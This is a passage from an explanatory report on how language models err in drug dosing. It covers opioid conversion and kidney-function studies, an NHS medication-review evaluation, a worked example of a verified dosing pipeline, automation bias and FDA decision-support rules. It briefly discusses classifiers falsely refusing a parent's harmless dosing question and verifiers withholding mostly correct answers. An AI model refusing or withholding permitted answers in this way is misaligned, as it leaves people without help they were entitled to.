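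Without reference material, the models generally had low accuracy in the tight range. Each model tended to repeat much the same wrong conversion ratio for a given pair of drugs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 mg of one drug is equivalent to 2 mg of another, but a model has learned 3 mg. It would convert 40 mg to 12 mg instead of 8 mg, and every other dose would also be 50% too high, even if it multiplied correctly.

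Asking the same model again would not expose a stable error like this, but asking a different model might, since the wrong ratios varied between models. Rewording the question might also expose it, because changes in wording accounted for 76% of the variation in answers to the same clinical scenario.

Marton and colleagues then added reference tables and explanations of the units to the prompt. More than half of the thirteen models now got a high proportion of conversions to morphine equivalents within the tight range. This suggests that many of the errors came from missing knowledge, which a source can supply. But as many as six models still fell short, so an operator would do better to have software look up the ratio and do the conversion.

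### Missing or misread facts about the patient

Kidney function is a common reason for changing a dose, because many drugs build up in the body when the kidneys clear them slowly. For *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (2026), researchers in Leipzig took the medication lists of 100 geriatric patients and asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Scite, a research assistant, whether each patient's doses needed adjusting. They asked in English and German and repeated every question eight days later, which produced 1,600 answers (100 × 4 × 2 × 2).

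The tests ran from 18 to 30 October 2024. Gemini was version 1.5 Flash, and ChatGPT used GPT-4o. The exact GPT-4o version is uncertain because the paper lists one dated 20 November 2024, three weeks after the tests ended.

A pharmacist scored the answers out of 21 points. In English, ChatGPT's median score was 76.2% and Copilot's was 71.4%, while Gemini's median in German was 42.9%. Only eight of the 21 points depend on whether the dosing advice is right and precise, so these percentages are not shares of correct doses. In principle, an answer that got every dose wrong could still earn 13 points, or 62%, for being complete, citing suitable references and recommending professional advice.

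ChatGPT, Copilot and Scite scored lower for patients with worse kidney function, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.36, and their answers also became potentially more harmful. The average potential harm was mild even for patients with severely reduced function, but a few answers could still have been dangerous. Only eight patients were in that group and none had kidney failure, so there is the least evidence about the patients who most need a correct dose adjustment.

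Some of these questions may have had no single right answer. The prompt contained only a measure of kidney function and the name, dose and frequency of each medicine. The researchers acknowledge that the right dose can also depend on body weight, dialysis, the reason for taking the drug, and whether the kidney problem is acute or chronic. They kept the prompt short to make the cases comparable and to imitate a hurried doctor. A careful pharmacist might well have asked for more information before answering.

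*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* provides the best evidence on errors of context, drawn from real patients' records. It tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, without reference sources. An experienced clinician judged the model's reviews of 277 patients in October and November 2025. The model flagged all 206 patients who had a medication problem and correctly found no problem in 59 of the other 71. But it was fully correct for only 130 patients (46.9%), either identifying every problem and proposing the right remedy or correctly proposing nothing.

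The researchers found 178 separate failures. Of these, 25 (14%) were factual errors, such as an error about what a tablet contains. The other 153 were failures to apply knowledge to the patient.

- In 51, the system acted confidently when it should have looked for more information. It told one patient to stop methotrexate because of an interaction with a painkiller, without suggesting that anyone consult the specialist team, although stopping could cause a serious illness to return.
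- In 49, it followed a guideline that did not suit the patient. It wanted to restart four kinds of heart medicine for a frail 80-year-old woman who had stopped them nine months earlier.
- In 30, it misunderstood how British healthcare works. One woman took a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg ramipril tablet to make up 3.75 mg, a dose that no single tablet provides. The system treated the second tablet as a duplicate and recommended stopping it.
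- In 23, it chose a sensible goal but an unsafe way of reaching it, such as stopping amitriptyline at once instead of reducing it gradually.

The model made the ramipril error even though its prompt included a note that doctors often combine prescriptions to reach a dose. The prompt also included an instruction to consider whether a patient was receiving end-of-life care. Instructions alone did not make the model apply these points reliably.

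However, the test probably caused some of the failures. The prompt required a specific action and allowed referral to a specialist only if the model also stated what should happen. The model could not ask questions, and the records contained codes without the doctors' written notes. A system that could ask for missing facts might have a lower share of context errors. The ratio of about six context errors to one factual error comes from reviews of long medication lists and may not hold when a parent asks about a single medicine.

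The researchers judged that most of the failures would have caused no harm (48.3%) or mild harm (43.5%) if somebody had followed the advice without checking it. Another 7.5% would have caused moderate harm, and one failure could have caused severe harm. That failure was advice to stop verapamil immediately, given without recognising that the patient needed it to control their heart rate.

### Which errors a source check can catch

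| Cause of the error | Example | Would a reference source reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 12 × 15 comes out as 1,800 | Only if the checker repeats the multiplication |
| Wrong fact about the medicine | A false ratio between two opioids | Yes, if the source is current and covers both drugs |
| Missing fact about the patient | Nobody has stated the child's weight | No, somebody has to ask |
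| Misread fact about the patient | Two ramipril tablets look like a duplicate | Rarely, because the source does not record what the doctor intended |

In the NHS test, a perfect check against drug references and guidelines could have removed at most the 25 factual failures, leaving 153 others. The researchers suggest automatic lookups for drug ingredients, which were involved in five of the 25. A lookup could in principle also catch another 11, which involved thresholds that contradicted British guidelines.

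Source checks still matter for dosing. A parent's question about one medicine involves far fewer patient facts than a review of a 15-drug prescription, and a wrong dose figure can do serious harm on its own. But the system has to collect the facts about the patient before it consults the label.

### One question through every check

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot, "How much should I give my son for his fever?" and names a children's medicine invented for this example. Its label gives a single dose of 15 mg per kilogram and a daily limit of 60 mg per kilogram, and the suspension contains 120 mg in 5 ml. All the figures are illustrative, and nobody should use them to dose a child.

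A content classifier first scores the question. The score might be 0.02 against a threshold of 0.5, so the question passes. If the classifier had wrongly flagged the question, the parent would have received a refusal, and no later check could have corrected it. An operator would normally run the classifier on the finished answer too, but it would pass both "180 mg" and "1,800 mg".

The system next checks for missing facts. The parent has not given the boy's weight, so the system cannot determine a dose and has to ask. The same message can ask for his age, the strength printed on the bottle, any doses he has had in the past 24 hours, and any illnesses or other medicines. The parent replies that the boy is two, weighs 12 kg, has had two doses of 7.5 ml, and has no other illnesses or medicines. The bottle's label reads 120 mg in 5 ml.

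Asking for the child's age helps the system catch the confusion of pounds and kilograms described earlier. If the parent had typed 26 because the scales showed pounds, the software could flag 26 kg as implausible at that age and ask for the weight again.

The system then retrieves the label by looking up the exact product and strength. It accepts only a label that covers oral use in children and is in force today. It finds one, the third revision, in force since 1 March 2026. If it had found no such label, or two that disagreed, it would have stopped here. This lookup also guards against invented medicines, which models sometimes describe as if they were real. An open web search would be a poor substitute, because in the test described earlier it led GPT-4o to give false warnings about safe drug combinations.

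Software copies the dose per kilogram, the daily limit and the strength from the record, so the language model never writes these figures itself.

A calculator then works out the single dose, which is 180 mg or 7.5 ml as before, and adds it to what the boy has already had:

total for the day = 2 × 180 + 180 = 540 mg

daily limit = 12 × 60 = 720 mg

A third dose would therefore keep the boy within the limit, but a fifth would exceed it by bringing the total to 900 mg. If the label also sets a minimum interval between doses, the record needs a field for it, and the system has to prompt for the time of the boy's last dose.

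The formula should be fixed, tested code. If the language model writes new code for every question, the program may run without any warning and still return a wrong number. *Silent numerical failures in large language model–generated pharmacokinetic simulation code* (2026) benchmarks this kind of failure using a dosing model for the anaesthetic propofol.

The citation test is then applied to the draft answer, "Give 7.5 ml, which is 180 mg", which includes a link to the label and a line of working. Software confirms that the link opens the third revision of the label. A verifier confirms that the cited line gives 15 mg per kilogram as a single dose, and that 7.5 ml follows from this line, the medicine's strength and the boy's weight. If the link were broken, the system should repair it and keep the dose, because a broken link is not evidence that the dose is wrong.

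Finally, the system has to decide whether to release the answer. If an error does 99 times as much harm as a right answer does good, then under the threshold formula the system should release the answer only if its probability of being right is more than 0.99. The past accuracy of answers that passed the same checks is a better basis for estimating this probability than the model's stated confidence, which would be unreliable.

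If a check fails or the probability is too low, the system should abstain, explain why, and direct the parent to a pharmacist, or to urgent care if the boy's symptoms require it.

### What a verifier changes in 1,000 answers

To estimate that probability, suppose a system writes 1,000 draft answers to dosing questions and 40 of them are wrong. A verifier flags 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. These rates are invented to show the calculation.

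| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 912 | 8 | 920 |
| Held back | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| All drafts | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |

The error rate among released answers falls from 4% to 8 ÷ 920, or about 0.9%. In general, if e is the share of drafts that are wrong, s the share of wrong ones the verifier catches, and f the share of right ones it flags, the error rate after checking is

e(1 − s) / (e(1 − s) + (1 − e)(1 − f)).

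With the 99-point penalty, releasing all 1,000 drafts would score 960 − 40 × 99 = −3,000, far worse than answering nothing. Releasing only the 920 scores 912 − 8 × 99 = 120. The verifier makes the system worth using, but only by a small margin. If ten of the released answers were wrong instead of eight, the score would be negative.

As with the classifiers' false alarms, most of the answers the verifier holds back (48 of 80) are right. An operator who deleted all the held answers would lose three right answers for every two wrong ones removed.

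A 5% false-alarm rate is optimistic. OpenAI's document guardrail wrongly flagged about 19% of supported statements, and the products tested on paediatric prescriptions did no better. The next table applies their English results to the same 1,000 drafts.

| Checker | Released | Wrong among released | Held back | Right among held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative verifier | 920 | 8 (0.9%) | 80 | 48 |
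| Copilot's rates | 737 | 1.3 (0.2%) | 263 | 224 |
| GPT-5's rates | 708 | 4 (0.6%) | 292 | 256 |
| GPT-4o's rates | 779 | 10.7 (1.4%) | 221 | 192 |

These products checked whole prescriptions without access to a label, so a verifier with the right document should raise fewer false alarms. At GPT-5's rates, however, the system would release fewer wrong answers than with the illustrative verifier but withhold more than a quarter of all its answers, and most of those withheld would be correct.

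### Errors that the checks share

The calculation above assumes that the verifier is equally likely to catch every wrong answer. Suppose instead that 10 of the 40 errors come from an outdated label, and the verifier checks answers against the same label. It approves all 10 because they match the label. It catches 24 of the other 30 (80%) and misses 6. The system then releases 912 right answers and 16 wrong ones, an error rate of 16 ÷ 928, or about 1.7%.

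The number of wrong answers released has doubled to 16, so with the 99-point penalty the score falls from 120 to 912 − 16 × 99 = −672. The verifier now catches 24 of the 40 wrong answers, or 60%, but a test based on the outdated label would still give 80%, because it would count the 10 shared errors as correct answers.

If all 40 errors come from the shared label, the verifier catches none of them but withholds 48 right answers. The error rate is then 40 ÷ 952, or 4.2%, slightly higher than with no verifier.

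Adding a second verifier works well only if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Suppose the second verifier also catches 80% of the wrong answers that reach it and flags 5% of the right ones.

| | One verifier | Two verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| No shared errors | 8 wrong (0.9%) | 1.6 wrong (0.2%) |
| 10 errors from a shared label | 16 wrong (1.7%) | 11.2 wrong (1.3%) |

If both verifiers use the outdated label, the second removes about five of the 16 wrong answers and withholds another 46 right ones. Updating the label would remove eight wrong answers and withhold no right ones. An operator should find out what the verifiers have in common before adding another.

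Checks can share more than a label. If the parent gives the wrong weight, the calculator, the citation test and the verifier all use it, and the result passes all three checks. Models can also make the same factual error about a drug, as described earlier, though the varied conversion ratios in the opioid tests suggest that their errors do not always coincide.

Occasional checks from outside the system are the best way to find shared errors. For example, a pharmacist could take a random sample of the released answers and work out each dose from the manufacturer's current label, obtained separately. But shared errors are rare among released answers. If 10 of 928 answers contain one, a random sample of 100 has about a 68% chance of including at least one of those 10, so the operator would need to take a larger sample or repeat the check regularly.

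### The person who reviews the answers

A pharmacist could check the 80 held answers in the first example. At three minutes each, this would take four hours, while checking all 920 released answers would take 46. Checking the held answers is also a better use of the pharmacist's time, because 40% of them are wrong, compared with about 0.9% of the released ones.

Suppose the pharmacist misses 10% of the errors in the held answers and changes no right ones. The 80 held answers then leave 3.2 errors, and the whole set of 1,000 has 8 + 3.2 = 11.2, or 1.1%, with every question answered. But if seeing the system's figure makes the pharmacist miss 40%, the held answers leave 12.8 errors and the total is 20.8, or 2.1%. Both miss rates are invented, but they show why it matters whether people defer to the software.

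Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated suggestions. It can cause errors of commission, such as approving a wrong dose because the system proposed it, and errors of omission, such as missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

The NHS researchers looked for this effect in their own clinician, who saw the system's verdict on each patient before judging it. They ran the system ten more times on each patient. If the clinician had judged independently, these repeat runs should have agreed with the clinician about as often as the original run did. The original agreed on 265 of the 277 patients, or 95.7%. A patient whom the system had flagged was flagged again 96.4% of the time, but one whom it had passed was passed again only 62.9% of the time. From these rates, the researchers estimated that a repeat run would agree with the clinician on

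(206 × 0.964 + 71 × 0.629) ÷ 277 ≈ 87.8%

of patients. They attribute the gap of 7.9 percentage points to anchoring, a tendency to stay close to the first judgement one sees.

The clinician also agreed with the system about all 59 patients it had passed, although in repeat runs the system raised a concern about more than a third of such patients. Those concerns may have been false alarms, or the clinician may have missed some real problems because nothing on the screen pointed to them.

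The researchers call 7.9 points the minimum effect of anchoring, but that claim is too strong. The study had only one clinician, and nobody judged the same patients without seeing the system's output. The researchers also chose 100 of the original 300 patients by whether the system flagged them, which could have produced part of the gap. The result gives some reason to suspect automation bias but doesn't reliably measure its size.

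Software can also make clinicians more accurate. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* cites a trial of 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, in which some clinicians had a GPT-4o "safety net" in their records system. They made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. An operator could plausibly get this benefit without the deference by having the pharmacist work out a dose from the label before seeing the system's figure, though this would take longer.

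### Whether a clinician can check the basis of a recommendation

American regulators have made independent review part of the test for whether software counts as a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets a legal exemption for some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA issued the current version on 29 January 2026, replacing one from 6 January. The guidance is not binding, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the criteria in the law have not changed.

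Software is exempt only if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals from devices, and it must work from medical information such as patient records, guidelines or drug labels. It must support a health professional's decision, and it must let the professional independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs the software needs and describe its method, the data behind it and the clinical validation results in plain language. It also recommends that the output show relevant facts about the patient, including any that are missing or unexpected.

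The dosing system in the worked example could do much of this. A pharmacist would see the weight, the line of the label with its revision and date, and the multiplication. If the child's record did not cover kidney function, the system could flag that. A language model that wrote "180 mg" from memory would have no such basis to show. It could generate an explanation afterwards, but the explanation would not have shaped the answer, just as some citations do not shape the claims beside them.

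A system that returns exactly one dose may be regulated as a device, because the FDA does not treat a specific treatment directive as support for a professional's decision. But the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples of exempt software recommends how to use a prescription drug in line with the drug's current approved label. Software that calculates a dose from the label for a pharmacist to review might qualify on either ground.

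The FDA, however, does not consider software for a critical, time-sensitive task to meet the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of its advice. A dose calculator for resuscitation would therefore be a device even if it displayed every step. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has still not explained when a decision counts as time-critical, so developers of software for a busy hospital ward, for example, cannot be sure whether their product is a device.

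The fourth criterion concerns what software enables people to do, which they may not do in practice. The clinician in the NHS study had the same patient records as the system and could have checked every recommendation against them, yet the results suggest anchoring. The FDA states that some developers may need usability tests to determine whether their design meets the criterion. A useful test for a dosing system would be to plant some wrong doses among its answers and count how many the pharmacists catch.

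None of this would exempt a system that advises the parent directly. The FDA treats software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device, although it does not enforce the rules for some low-risk products. Covington notes that the 2026 guidance otherwise focuses on tools for professionals. The legal tests depend on a product's intended use, so the provider of a general chatbot might argue that its terms of use rule out medical purposes, but a company that built a dosing service for parents could hardly do so. To use the exemption, that company would have to give the dose to a pharmacist, who would then advise the parent.
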